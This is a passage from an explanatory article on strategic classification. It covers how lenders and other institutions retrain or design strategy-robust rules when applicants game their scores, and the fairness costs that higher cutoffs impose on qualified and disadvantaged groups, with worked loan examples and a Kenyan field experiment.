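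## What happens when the institution only retrains

Institutions often respond to gaming by retraining their models on recent applicants. They already do this to keep up with other changes, so it needs no special design. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) calls keeping a rule secret and updating it periodically the "industry approach". Institutions hope that when applicants learn to game one version, the next will correct for it.

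### The climbing bar

In the loan example, applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, those who start at 60 or above would repay, and everyone can raise their score by up to 10 points. Suppose 1,000 new people apply each year and the lender sets the bar at a whole number. Each year it picks the bar that would have led to the fewest mistakes on last year's applicants, given the scores they applied with.

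The first bar is 60. The 100 applicants who start between 50 and 60 all move up to exactly 60, and all of them default. A bar at 61 would have kept them out and lost only the ten good borrowers between 60 and 61, so the lender raises the bar to 61. The next year, the 100 applicants who start between 51 and 61 all move up to 61. The 90 who started below 60 default and the other ten repay, so the lender raises the bar again.

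With each step, the group at the bar contains ten more good borrowers and ten fewer bad ones. At 65, it contains 50 of each. Raising the bar to 66 would keep out all of them and another ten between 65 and 66, so the lender stops raising it.

| Year | Bar | Bad borrowers accepted | Good borrowers who pay to pass | Their total cost, in loans' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 61 | 90 | 10 | 0.5 |
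| 3 | 62 | 80 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 63 | 70 | 30 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 64 | 60 | 40 | 8 |
| 6 and after | 65 | 50 a year | 50 a year | 12.5 a year |

Before the cutoff score reaches 65, the lender makes 400 bad loans, and good borrowers spend the value of 15 loans raising their scores. After that, one in nine loans still defaults.

Retraining never raises the lender's bar to 70, where the lender would make no mistakes. The lender judges a bar of 66 by how people responded to 65 instead of how they would respond to 66. A more flexible model wouldn't help, because the good and bad borrowers at 65 now have the same score.

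### Stable rules and best rules

Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of this feedback. They call a prediction *performative* if acting on it changes the outcomes or other data that the model is meant to predict. Gaming is one cause, but a bank can also make default more likely by charging a higher interest rate to a borrower it expects to default.

Let θ stand for the model's parameters, z for one applicant's features and outcome, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on that applicant. D(θ) is the distribution of applicants that the institution sees after it deploys θ. Retraining chooses

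next θ = the model with the lowest average loss on D(current θ).

A rule is *performatively stable* if retraining gives the same rule. It is *performatively optimal* if no other rule has a lower loss when each rule's loss is measured after people respond to it. In strategic classification, the optimal rule is the most accurate strategy-robust rule.

In the loan example, every bar from 65 to 70 is stable, but only 70 is optimal. A lender that starts at 60 stops at the first stable bar it reaches, which is the least accurate of them. The lender can check that a rule is stable by retraining once. But to check that it is optimal, the lender has to compare it with every other rule, judging each on the data that rule would produce, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.

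### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ/β.

The three symbols measure the following:

- ε is how strongly people react to a change in the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data move by at most εd on average.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss as the model changes. When γ is high, the best model stands out clearly, so a small change in the data moves it only a little.
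- β is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. When β is high, a small change in the data can move the best model a long way.

If two models are a distance d apart, retraining from each gives models that are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. When εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds of retraining bring any starting model about a thousand times closer to the stable rule. When it is 1 or more, retraining may never settle.

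Perdomo and colleagues simulated repeated retraining with credit records for 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten features. The model settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to change, but failed to settle when they were easy enough to change.

An institution can raise γ by penalizing models with large weights, but Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) that a strong penalty may remove the stable rules worth finding. They also prove that just past the condition, finding even an approximately stable rule can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. This is a worst-case result, but it means that a better retraining method cannot solve the problem in general.

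The condition also requires a smooth loss and data that change gradually with the model, and cutoffs can violate both. The theorem does not cover the loan example, although the bar in that example does settle.

### How good a stable rule is

When people react weakly, the stable rule is close to the best one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data.

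When people react more strongly, retraining can converge to the worst rule available, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves. Here is a simple case. The model is a single number θ, people respond so that the data become z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. For any fixed z, the best choice is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and brings it closer to zero. But once people have responded, the loss is

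θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −θ²/4,

which is highest at zero. Each retraining therefore improves the fit to existing data and makes the final result worse. This happens even though ε is 0.75 and γ/β is 1, so the condition for convergence holds.

### Cycling

Retraining can also cycle without settling on one rule. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, study rules with one feature and a cutoff. They prove that a stable cutoff exists if everyone games or nobody does, but not if some randomly chosen applicants never game.

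Suppose one in ten loan applicants never games. The lender raises the bar to 65 as before and makes 50 mistakes that year. It accepts 45 bad borrowers who gamed and rejects five good ones who started between 60 and 65 and stayed there. According to that year's records, lowering the bar to 60 would let in the five good borrowers and no additional bad ones, so the lender lowers it. The next applicants respond to the new bar, the number of bad borrowers accepted doubles to 90, and the lender starts raising the bar again.

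This cycle depends on people moving exactly to the bar, and they may not be that precise. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt point to credit scores from 2003, which showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for prime loans. Lenders may have used other cutoffs or information as well. If some people overshoot and others fall short, the data can change smoothly with the bar. The three researchers prove that there is then at least a locally stable bar, meaning that no small adjustment to it would do better on the data it produces.

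Colombia's poverty scores had sharp jumps, as did New York's high school exit exam scores until reforms in 2012. In New York, teachers grading the exams were raising scores to just above the cutoffs. Exact gaming may therefore be more likely when someone who knows the rule can edit the record.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows how an institution can avoid cycling by keeping all its past models and picking one at random for each decision. For common smooth losses and suitable update methods, the paper proves that this mixture becomes stable on average, however people respond. But two applicants with identical features could get different decisions by chance, and the mixture is not guaranteed to be the best rule.

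### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The lender in the example learns about each year's defaults before it sets the next bar. If it took three years to find out, the bar would take 15 years to rise from 60 to 65, and the lender would make 1,200 bad loans instead of 400. Björkegren and colleagues note that a social media platform may take years to discover that foreign actors have gamed its ranking system. In their simulations, which were separate from their field experiment in Kenya, periodic retraining sometimes performed poorly and settled slowly or not at all.

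Lenders usually don't find out whether the people they rejected would have repaid. A lender will still raise a bar that is too low, because it sees the defaults at the bar, but it may not lower one that is too high. Suppose the lender overreacts and sets the bar at 80. It accepts people who started at 70 or above, all of whom repay. Each year it also rejects 100 good borrowers who started between 60 and 70, and its repayment records don't show the mistake. To discover it, the lender would have to lend to some people below the bar.

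Some institutions fill in missing outcomes with their own model's decisions, which can lower the bar instead of raising it. If the lender did this at a bar of 60, it would count everyone who had moved up to 60 as a good borrower. Nobody would be left between 50 and 60, so any bar in that gap would fit the records equally well. A training method that chose the middle of the gap would lower the bar by 5 points each round. After ten rounds the bar would be at 10, which everyone can reach.

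Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, prove that when an institution retrains on a mixture of human and model labels, its acceptance rate rises every round and, if human labels are scarce enough, the model eventually accepts everyone. Applicants adapt to the latest model, which then labels more of them qualified, so the next model accepts more applicants. In their experiments, acceptance tended towards 100% on many datasets when there was one new human label for every 20 model labels.

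Xie and Zhang assume that applicants who change their features actually become better qualified, so their result doesn't describe pure gaming. Even under this assumption, the share of qualified applicants can fall over time, because applicants have less reason to improve when the model accepts more of them.

### Who leads and who follows

Retraining more often may change how applicants behave, because the side that adapts more slowly effectively leads and the other side responds. For example, when a spam filter is retrained faster than spammers adapt, the spammers lead. Zrnic and colleagues calculate how which side leads can affect both sides.

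In one example, an institution predicts an outcome with linear regression, and applicants can shift their features by up to three standard deviations to raise their predictions. If the institution leads, its model misses 90% of the variation that the features could have explained without gaming. If it follows, the model misses only 50%, and the rise in applicants' average prediction is two thirds larger. Both sides do better because applicants who expect a quick response shift by only one standard deviation. Shifting further would make the institution rely less on their features.

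The example treats applicants as a group that chooses one shared shift. A single loan applicant has no reason to hold back, because one application hardly affects the next model. The result therefore seems more relevant to large spammers or to coordinated groups, such as the ride-hailing drivers who log off together. It also depends on the model having no constant term, as does Handina and Mazumdar's regression example.

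A lender that waits years for defaults probably adapts more slowly than its applicants. Zrnic and colleagues describe how such an institution can try small variations of its rule, wait for people to respond, and move towards the ones that work better. In the loan example, a lender that tried 66 after 65 would make ten fewer mistakes, and further trials would lead it to 70. Unlike ordinary retraining, this method compares rules by their results after applicants respond. It doesn't require an estimate of manipulation costs, but each trial has to run until the outcomes are known.

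### When many institutions adapt

*Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2026) models institutions that learn by copying more successful ones, which creates a loop similar to retraining. Each institution sets a medium or a high bar. Qualified applicants can apply as they are or raise their features further, which reduces their payoff by 5. Unqualified applicants can fake their features, which reduces their payoff by 1, or really improve, which reduces it by 5. An applicant gains 50 from being accepted. An institution gains 15 when it accepts a qualified applicant and loses 50 when it accepts a faker.

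The medium bar lets fakers in, while the high bar accepts only qualified applicants who have spent resources to raise their features. Applicants copy more successful people like themselves, and both applicants and the institution occasionally switch strategy at random.

In a model by Couto and colleagues with 100 institutions and equal numbers of qualified and unqualified applicants, every institution set a high bar nearly all the time. All decisions were then correct, but every qualified applicant had to make an extra effort to meet the bar. When the researchers let institutions detect faking at a medium bar, institutions kept that bar, unqualified applicants improved, and qualified applicants needed no extra effort.

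With only ten institutions, the costly state returned about 14% of the time, even though the medium bar could detect faking. A chance switch to a high bar can spread through ten institutions more easily than through 100. But when 80% of applicants were qualified and the medium bar could not detect faking, the costly state was most common with about 30 institutions rather than with the fewest.

The study's fairness measure is the share of qualified applicants who have to pay. It doesn't compare social groups. The payoffs are invented, so the percentages are not forecasts for real lending markets.

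### Where retraining is enough

Retraining doesn't require the institution to know how far applicants can move, so there is no risk of overestimating that distance. In the loan example, retraining halves the number of bad borrowers accepted each year, and good borrowers pay only a quarter as much at 65 as they would at 70.

Retraining works even better when applicants can't raise their scores much. If they could add only two points, the lender would raise the cutoff once, to 61, and then accept ten bad borrowers a year out of 1,000 applicants. Estimating manipulation costs may not be worth the expense for such a lender.

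## The case for strategy-robust rules

Retraining corrects for gaming only after the institution has made bad decisions. A strategy-robust rule can prevent many of them. In the loan example, a lender that knows how far applicants can raise their scores can set its bar at 70 in the first year and avoid all the bad loans that retraining allows.

The case for strategy-robust rules is strongest when places are limited and some applicants can game more than others, because anyone who wins a place by gaming takes it from someone better qualified. In Colombia, people would have gained less by lying if the poverty score had used facts that are harder to fake, although no formula helps much if an official can rewrite every answer. In the Indonesian experiment, some households hid televisions but there was no sign that they misreported rooms or toilets, which suggests that some facts are harder to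 fake than others.

An institution can also publish a strategy-robust rule without ruining its accuracy, because it chose the rule assuming applicants would know it.

Raising the cutoff offsets gaming that everyone can do equally. To protect people who can't or won't game, the institution also has to give less weight to features that are easy to fake.

### How to build a robust rule

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes a method for designing strategy-robust rules. The institution measures how hard each feature is for applicants to change and uses these measurements to predict how they would respond to any rule it might publish. It then picks the rule it predicts will be most accurate after applicants respond.

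In their model, an applicant's benefit rises steadily with their score, as when a higher score brings a larger loan. Each further change to a feature costs more than the last. If a feature has weight w in the score and cost c, an applicant changes it by w/c, which raises their score by w²/c. Halving the weight cuts this gain to a quarter, because applicants change the feature half as much and each unit of change adds half as much to the score.

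Suppose a lender estimates applicants' ability to repay from their card use and job history. The estimate from card use has a typical error of 5 points, and the estimate from job history has a typical error of 10. If no applicant games the model, the most accurate weighted average gives card use a weight of 0.8 and job history a weight of 0.2.

Now suppose half the applicants can change their card use, at a cost of c = 0.05, and nobody can change their job history. The lender knows the average gain from gaming and subtracts it from every score, but can't tell who gamed.

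| Weight on card use | Weight on job history | Gamer's lead over an equally able non-gamer | Typical error without gaming | Typical error with gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 12.8 points | 4.5 points | 7.8 points |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 points | 5.6 points | 6.1 points |
| 0 | 1 | None | 10 points | 10 points |

Equal weights are close to the best choice here. They make the score slightly less accurate if nobody games it, but considerably more accurate if people do. Dropping card use is worse than ignoring gaming, because even a feature that people can fake carries some information. Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that excluding the most easily changed features sometimes made predictions worse for this reason.

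With any number of features, the institution chooses the weights w and a constant a that minimize the average of

(y − a − w·(x + w/c))².

Here y is the score the applicant should get, x is the applicant's features before gaming, and w/c is each weight divided by the cost of changing that feature. Ordinary regression minimizes the same expression without w/c.

If everyone found gaming equally easy, the lender could subtract the same amount from every score and keep its original weights. It needs new weights because some people can game more easily than others. Sometimes it should give a feature more weight because people game it. For example, if good borrowers can change their card use more easily than bad borrowers can, a change in card use is a sign of a good borrower.

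### A guarantee for some kinds of cost

Hardt and colleagues proved that an institution can find a nearly optimal rule from past records if manipulation costs are *separable*. In the simplest case, this means that every set of features has a price, g, and that moving from x to x' costs the difference in price:

c(x, x') = max(0, g(x') − g(x)).

For example, a family with 50 books that wants 100 pays for 50 more. An applicant pays nothing to move to a cheaper set of features.

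Under such costs, applicants pay nothing to swap their features for others of the same price. Everyone who can afford the cheapest accepted features will therefore get in, and the rest of the rule makes no difference. So the institution loses nothing by replacing a complicated rule with a cutoff on price. To find the best cutoff, it calculates the price of each past applicant's features, counts the mistakes each possible cutoff would produce after applicants change their features in response, and picks the cutoff with the fewest.

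Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough records, this method almost certainly gives

strategic accuracy ≥ the highest strategic accuracy of any rule − ε,

where ε is as small a margin as the institution wants. The result holds however complicated the true difference between qualified and unqualified people is. Taken literally, their formula requires about 400,000 records to get within 10 percentage points of the best rule with 95% confidence. This is a cautious bound, and choosing a single cutoff usually takes far fewer.

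But even the best rule may be inaccurate. Suppose one set of features belongs to people who repay and another to people who default, and both cost $300. The second group can switch to the first group's features for free, so no rule can separate the two groups.

Many real costs are not separable. For example, a borrower can't trade ten years in the same job for savings of equal value. Hardt and colleagues prove that, for costs in general, finding a rule very close to the best one is NP-hard, even if the institution already knows who is qualified. This means no known method does it efficiently in every case.

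They also tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using assumed costs for the spammers. The robust classifier outperformed a standard linear classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed costs were quite inaccurate. Mixtures of the two were often both accurate and resistant to gaming.

### Training non-linear models

The guarantee does not cover a neural network with realistic costs, so the institution has to train the network against simulated applicants. In 2026, Geary and colleagues published a method for this. At each step, a program searches for the lowest-cost change that would get each rejected applicant accepted, and discards any change that costs more than acceptance is worth. It then adjusts the network to reduce the errors that remain after these changes.

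An older method makes the adjustment as if applicants' new features were fixed. The new method also calculates how their responses would change if the network changed:

total effect on error = direct effect + effect through applicants' responses.

In the loan example, retraining stops at a bar of 65 because it treats applicants' scores as fixed. A method that accounts for how applicants respond keeps raising the bar until it reaches 70.

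Geary and colleagues tested their method on nine datasets, setting the cost of changing features so that about half the cases in each dataset could game a linear model. Compared with ordinary training, their method gave higher strategic accuracy on seven datasets, by about 1 to 5 percentage points. On Give Me Some Credit, it rose from 61.2% to 64.2%. The method tied on one of the other two datasets and did slightly worse on the other.

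No method was best on every dataset. On one, the older approach reached 86.0% when Geary and colleagues combined it with their better simulation of applicants, while the full new method reached 64.5%. They also tested only small networks and no other kind of non-linear model.

Geary and colleagues acknowledge that robust models can wrongly reject some people who would not otherwise have gamed. These people then have to game or risk rejection, and gaming can be a financial burden. In the loan example, a good borrower with a score of 65 is in this position when the bar is at 70.

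### A field experiment in Kenya

In 2019 and early 2020, Björkegren and colleagues tested robust rules on people who could game them. They worked in Nairobi with the Busara Center, a research organization, and enrolled 1,557 adults with smartphones. The participants installed an app that imitated those of digital lenders, which use data on how people use their phones to decide whom to lend to. Around that time, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from such a lender. Gaming was already a problem for these lenders. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rule over several months, then took $30,000 in a single day.

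Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them. The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts, but not what people said or wrote.

The researchers first measured manipulation costs. In some weeks, participants got a fixed payment however they used their phones. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen payment for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Comparing these weeks let the researchers estimate how much a given payment changed each behaviour. When they joined, participants had discussed ways to change their phone use, so that they wouldn't have to discover every trick themselves.

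Texting was the easiest behaviour to change. Its estimated cost was 0.035, so paying a typical participant one cent per text would lead them to send about 29 (1/0.035) more texts a week. The same payment per call would lead to only about two more outgoing calls or one more incoming call.

Some people also found gaming easier than others did. It was about 9% easier for those who said they had advanced technical skills, and twice as easy for a person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for one at the 10th.

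The researchers then built a standard rule and a robust rule for each of several characteristics, using at most three features per rule. These were the rules for income:

| Feature | Manipulation cost | Standard rule, cents per action | Robust rule, cents per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls made | 0.480 | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | +0.07 | Not used |
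| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | Not used | −0.12 |

The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are harder to fake, and cuts the weight on sent texts by almost three quarters.

In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it predicted, for example, that they were high earners. In about two thirds of these weekly offers, chosen at random, the app also showed participants the exact formula and a calculator for working out what they would earn by changing their behaviour. Most participants who didn't see the formula had to guess, and often guessed wrong. Across all the rules, average behaviour moved in the rewarded direction 38.5% of the time when the formula was secret and 75.4% of the time when participants could see it.

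The researchers measured how far each payment was from the one that the person's true characteristics called for. Over eight characteristics, the typical errors were:

| Rule | Formula secret | Formula published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. A published robust rule had an error only 9.3% higher than that of a secret standard rule. Björkegren and colleagues put the latter figure at about 8% in the 2020 version of the study. The published robust rule's error was about 11% higher than that of the secret robust rule.

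When both rules were public, the robust one had an 11% smaller error, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the error was 5% smaller, but with only 164 weekly observations, a difference this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.495).

### How far the Kenyan result reaches

The experiment shows that a robust rule can do better than a standard one when real people know the formula. The size of the advantage is less certain, partly because Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) favoured characteristics for which the two rules differed enough to compare. They explain this choice in the online appendix and acknowledge that these rules may be unusually sensitive to gaming. Half of the eight characteristics were also measures of phone use that participants could imitate directly, such as the number of texts sent in the first week.

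Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence. Paying everyone the same average amount, regardless of phone use, would have raised the error for these two characteristics by less than 2% compared with the best predictions. A lender with better data would have more accuracy to lose from gaming.

Participants also had more reason to game than a borrower seeking the same sum, because they didn't have to repay the money. Payments averaged about $4 a week, close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya.

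The model of gaming predicted that publishing the robust rules would raise the error by 9.8%, and the actual increase was 9.3%. But it overestimated the error of the published standard rules, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. An institution that relied on the model alone would have greatly overestimated the benefit of using the robust rules.

Retraining might also have achieved much of the benefit. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, a repeatedly retrained rule almost matched the robust one after about four rounds. Its performance then began to decline, slightly for income and more seriously for intelligence, so an institution would have to know when to stop retraining.

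### Do complex features resist gaming?

Björkegren and colleagues found that complex behaviours were harder to change than simple ones. For example, participants could easily send more texts but found it harder to change how much their texting varied from day to day. They also found it harder to change how much the length of their calls varied than to change the average length.

This favours some complexity, because a lender could use features like these to replace simpler ones that people easily fake. It doesn't favour complex models, though, because all the rules in the experiment were linear, and a neural network that uses the number of texts sent still uses an easily faked feature.

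The comparison between features is also rough, because the researchers estimated each cost per unit of the feature, and one unit of day-to-day variation isn't equivalent to one text.

Some of the protection may come from applicants' confusion. The researchers classed measures of variation as hard to describe, and people in their focus groups struggled even with decimals. Participants had a week to respond to each offer, and borrowers with more time, or with software to help them, might learn to change the same features easily. If so, a complex feature protects the lender much as a secret rule does, for as long as applicants don't understand it.

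### When the costs are wrong or unequal

A robust rule depends on estimates of what it costs applicants to change their features, and a lender that greatly overestimates how much applicants can change can do worse than one that ignores gaming. Smaller mistakes in the estimates may be tolerable. The 2020 version of the Kenyan study includes a simulation, designed to show how badly standard methods can fail, in which gaming raised the standard rule's average squared error to 3,961. A robust rule based on the correct costs had an error of 1.9. A robust rule that used doubled cost estimates and ignored how changing one feature affects the cost of changing another had an error of 10.8. Two rounds of retraining then reduced that error to 2.5, so a rough robust rule can be a good starting point for retraining.

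Asking people to guess the costs is cheaper than running an experiment but less reliable. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, down from the 0.75 reported in the 2020 version of the paper. For the seven features in the final income and intelligence rules, the highest measured cost was about 100 times the lowest, while the highest guess was only about one and a half times the lowest.

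Even so, in a simulation of the income rule, the guesses produced about four fifths of the improvement that the measured costs did. They made no real difference for intelligence.

It is harder to design a single published rule when applicants differ in how much they can raise their scores, because the rule can't fit everyone. Suppose half the applicants in the loan example can add 10 points, half can add only 5, and the lender has money for everyone who passes. A bar at 60 gives the wrong decision for 7.5% of applicants. Any bar from 65 to 70 lowers this to 2.5%, which is the best the lender can do. A lender that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer one of these bars to another, even though they lead to different mistakes. At 65, all the mistakes are loans to bad borrowers who can add 10 points, while at 70 they are all rejections of good borrowers who can add only 5.

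The Kenyan method treats such differences as noise and gives less weight to the features they affect most. Much of its benefit came from this adjustment. When the researchers left the unexplained differences between people out of their model, it predicted the errors of published rules no better than a model that assumed nobody gamed. But they had to choose how much noise to assume. They first picked a level high enough to make the robust rules differ from the standard ones, then checked it against participants' behaviour and kept it in all but one week.

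The effort needed to game a rule can also change after an institution has measured it. A tailored cover letter took effort until language models could write one in seconds, and an employer relying on the old estimate would have trusted such letters far too much.

According to Geary and colleagues, research on institutions that don't know the costs, such as Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, has dealt only with linear models. An institution that wants a robust neural network therefore has less theory to rely on if its cost estimates are poor.

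There is also very little evidence from real applicants. Hardt and colleagues and Geary and colleagues tested their methods on real records, but they simulated the gaming, using assumptions about how hard it would be. Björkegren and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no other study that had built a robust rule and tested it on people trying to game it. Their study did not involve lending, hiring or admissions.

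A lender could randomly vary its rule to measure how hard gaming is for its own applicants. The 2026 appendix describes how to do this when each person applies only once. But during the trial, applicants with identical features could get different decisions, and the lender would bear the losses from any rule that proved easy to game.

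## The case against: who pays when the bar is raised

A strategy-robust rule makes fewer mistakes partly because it sets a higher standard for everyone, including people who were already qualified. Milli and colleagues argue that earlier researchers studying strategic classification considered only what the institution gained. They set out to measure what qualified applicants lose, and whether some groups lose more than others.

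### Why accuracy costs qualified applicants more

The *social burden* of a rule is the average cost that a qualified applicant would have to pay to get in:

social burden of f = average, over qualified applicants, of the lowest c(x, x') for which f(x') = 1.

In the loan example with a bar at 70, a quarter of good borrowers have to raise their scores to pass, at an average cost of 0.5, or half the value of a loan. The rest already pass and count as zero, so the average burden on good borrowers is ¼ × 0.5 = 0.125, or an eighth of the value of a loan.

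Milli and colleagues prove that any rule that is more accurate after gaming than the non-strategic rule also has a higher social burden. They assume that costs are *outcome-monotonic*, which means that they depend on an applicant's likelihood, the chance that someone with their features is qualified. Applicants can move to features with the same or a lower likelihood at no cost. Moving to a higher likelihood has a cost, which grows with the size of the increase.

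Under this assumption, every rule is in effect a bar on likelihood, because applicants always aim for the lowest likelihood that the rule accepts. If nobody games, the most accurate bar is a likelihood of one half. A lower bar would only admit more people who are probably unqualified, so the institution can gain accuracy only by raising the bar. Raising it never makes acceptance easier for any qualified applicant, and it makes acceptance harder for some.

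The burden grows faster as the bar gets higher. Moving the lender's bar from 60 to 65 raises accuracy from 90% to 95% and the burden from zero to 0.031. Moving it from 65 to 70 adds another five points of accuracy, but three times as much burden. More good borrowers fall short, and those who already fell short are further from the bar.

The theorem is less relevant to an institution that changes which features it uses. Suppose the number of credit cards and the length of payment history each separated good from bad borrowers perfectly in past records. A lender that ignored gaming might use either. If it used the number of cards, bad borrowers could open more. If it switched to payment history, which nobody can lengthen quickly, it would make no mistakes and good borrowers would not have to do anything extra to qualify. The assumption of outcome-monotonic costs excludes this case, because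 it makes both features equally hard to fake.

A feature that is hard to fake can still exclude qualified people if it is an imperfect measure of qualification. For example, a good borrower who has just moved to the country may be rejected for lacking a long payment history, which they can't buy.

### The gap between groups

The *social gap* is the social burden on a disadvantaged group minus the burden on an advantaged one. Milli and colleagues consider two kinds of disadvantage.

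Qualified members of one group may have features that make them look less qualified. For example, careless job applicants make more grammatical errors, but so do careful applicants who aren't native speakers. An employer that counts errors will therefore underrate qualified non-native speakers.

Alternatively, the groups may have the same features but different costs. A social media company might look for influencers by counting followers, which wealthy people can buy and others have to attract. If changes cost group B κ times as much as group A, then

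social gap = (κ − 1) × social burden on A.

The burden on A rises with the bar, so the gap does too. Milli and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, the gap also grows with the bar when the groups differ in their features.

In the loan example with two equal groups, a point costs members of A 0.1 and members of B 0.2. The table shows the effect of each bar when the lender can fund everyone who passes.

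| Bar | Burden on A | Burden on B | Social gap | Bad borrowers who get in | Good borrowers shut out | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A from 50, B from 55 | None | 7.5% |
| 65 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.031 | A from 55 | None | 2.5% |
| 67.5 | 0.070 | 0.141 | 0.070 | A from 57.5 | B below 62.5 | 2.5% |
| 70 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.125 | None | B below 65 | 2.5% |

Raising the bar from 60 to 65 prevents two thirds of the mistakes and puts a fairly small burden on good borrowers. Raising it further to 70 prevents no more mistakes, quadruples the burden on both groups and shuts out an eighth of the good borrowers in group B.

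### The credit-score study

Milli and colleagues illustrated their results with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, rescaled to 0 to 100. They counted a borrower as creditworthy if the borrower did not fall at least 90 days behind on any debt over the next 18 to 24 months. Creditworthy Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than creditworthy white borrowers, so any given bar would exclude a larger share of the creditworthy Black borrowers.

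The researchers then calculated the social gap for every possible bar, assuming that each extra point is equally hard to gain wherever a borrower starts. The gap grew as the bar rose. It grew faster when they assumed that points are harder for Black borrowers to gain, which they thought plausible because lower average wages make it harder to pay off debt.

The difference in scores is real, but nobody measured the cost of raising a score. If that cost is linear and the same for both groups, changing the cost per point changes the size of the gap but can't reverse it. The study is therefore good evidence that a higher bar would burden creditworthy Black borrowers more than creditworthy white borrowers, unless Black borrowers can raise their scores at a lower cost. It doesn't estimate how large the burden would be.

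### Who gets the wrong decision

With any bar from 65 to 70, the lender's only mistakes are loans to bad borrowers in A and rejections of good borrowers in B.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan prove in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) that this pattern is general. They assume that every change costs members of B at least as much as members of A, and that the institution must use the same rule for both groups. A bar high enough to keep out every unqualified member of A is then usually too high for some qualified members of B, while a bar low enough for every qualified member of B lets in unqualified members of A. The best single rule lies between these two bars, so any mistakes it makes are accepting unqualified members of A or rejecting qualified members of B. The same holds for rules with many features if costs are linear.

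The most accurate bar in this range depends on how the cost of gaining a point changes as scores rise. Hu and colleagues work this out for two groups of equal size with evenly spread scores, where one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. If every point costs the same, as in the loan example, all the bars are equally accurate. If each point costs more than the last, the highest bar is the most accurate, because the groups differ less there in how far they can raise their scores. If each point costs less than the last, the lowest bar is the most accurate.

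Lenders also have a financial reason to choose the high bar. A default usually costs a lender more than it would have earned from a good loan, so a lender in the example would rather turn away good borrowers in B than lend to bad ones in A. The lender then profits most from a bar at the high end of the range, while B's good borrowers would be better off with one at the low end.

### When a subsidy makes both groups worse off

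Hu and colleagues show that helping members of B with their costs, an obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off.

Suppose the lender, with its bar at 65, offers to pay half of what members of B spend on raising their scores. Each point now costs members of both groups 0.1, so everyone's reach is 10 and the lender can avoid all mistakes by moving the bar to 70. The table shows how much of their own money good borrowers in B spend.

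| Original score | Bar at 65, no subsidy | Bar at 70, half subsidized |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 62 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 65 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 68 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 70 and above | 0 | 0 |

Nobody in group B gains, and almost everyone between 60 and 70 pays more. In group A, good borrowers in the same range also pay more, and bad borrowers between 55 and 60 lose their loans. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the lender avoids 50 bad loans and pays subsidies equal to what 50 loans are worth to applicants. The lender gains overall if a default costs it more than a loan is worth to an applicant.

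If the bar had been at 70 from the start, the same subsidy would have let in the good borrowers in B between 60 and 65 and halved the cost for those between 65 and 70. A subsidy does harm when it leads the institution to raise the bar so far that reaching it costs applicants more, even with the discount.

In the main example from Hu and colleagues, members of group A are qualified if they score at least 40 out of 100, and members of group B if they score at least 30. Without a subsidy, the institution sets the bar at about 40, which admits all the qualified members of B and no unqualified ones. With a subsidy, it pays 44% of B's gaming costs and raises the bar to about 55. It then classifies every member of A correctly but rejects qualified members of B who score below 35, and those who still game their way in pay more than before.

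The theorem shows only that such cases exist, and the harm can be tiny. In another example, the institution pays 0.6% of B's costs and raises the bar from 55 to 55.2.

Hu and colleagues suggest that institutions can avoid the problem by keeping the same classification rule when they introduce a subsidy. In the loan example, the lender could leave the bar at 65. Good borrowers in B would then pay half as much, but the lender would also have to accept bad borrowers in B who start between 55 and 60.

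### People who game imperfectly

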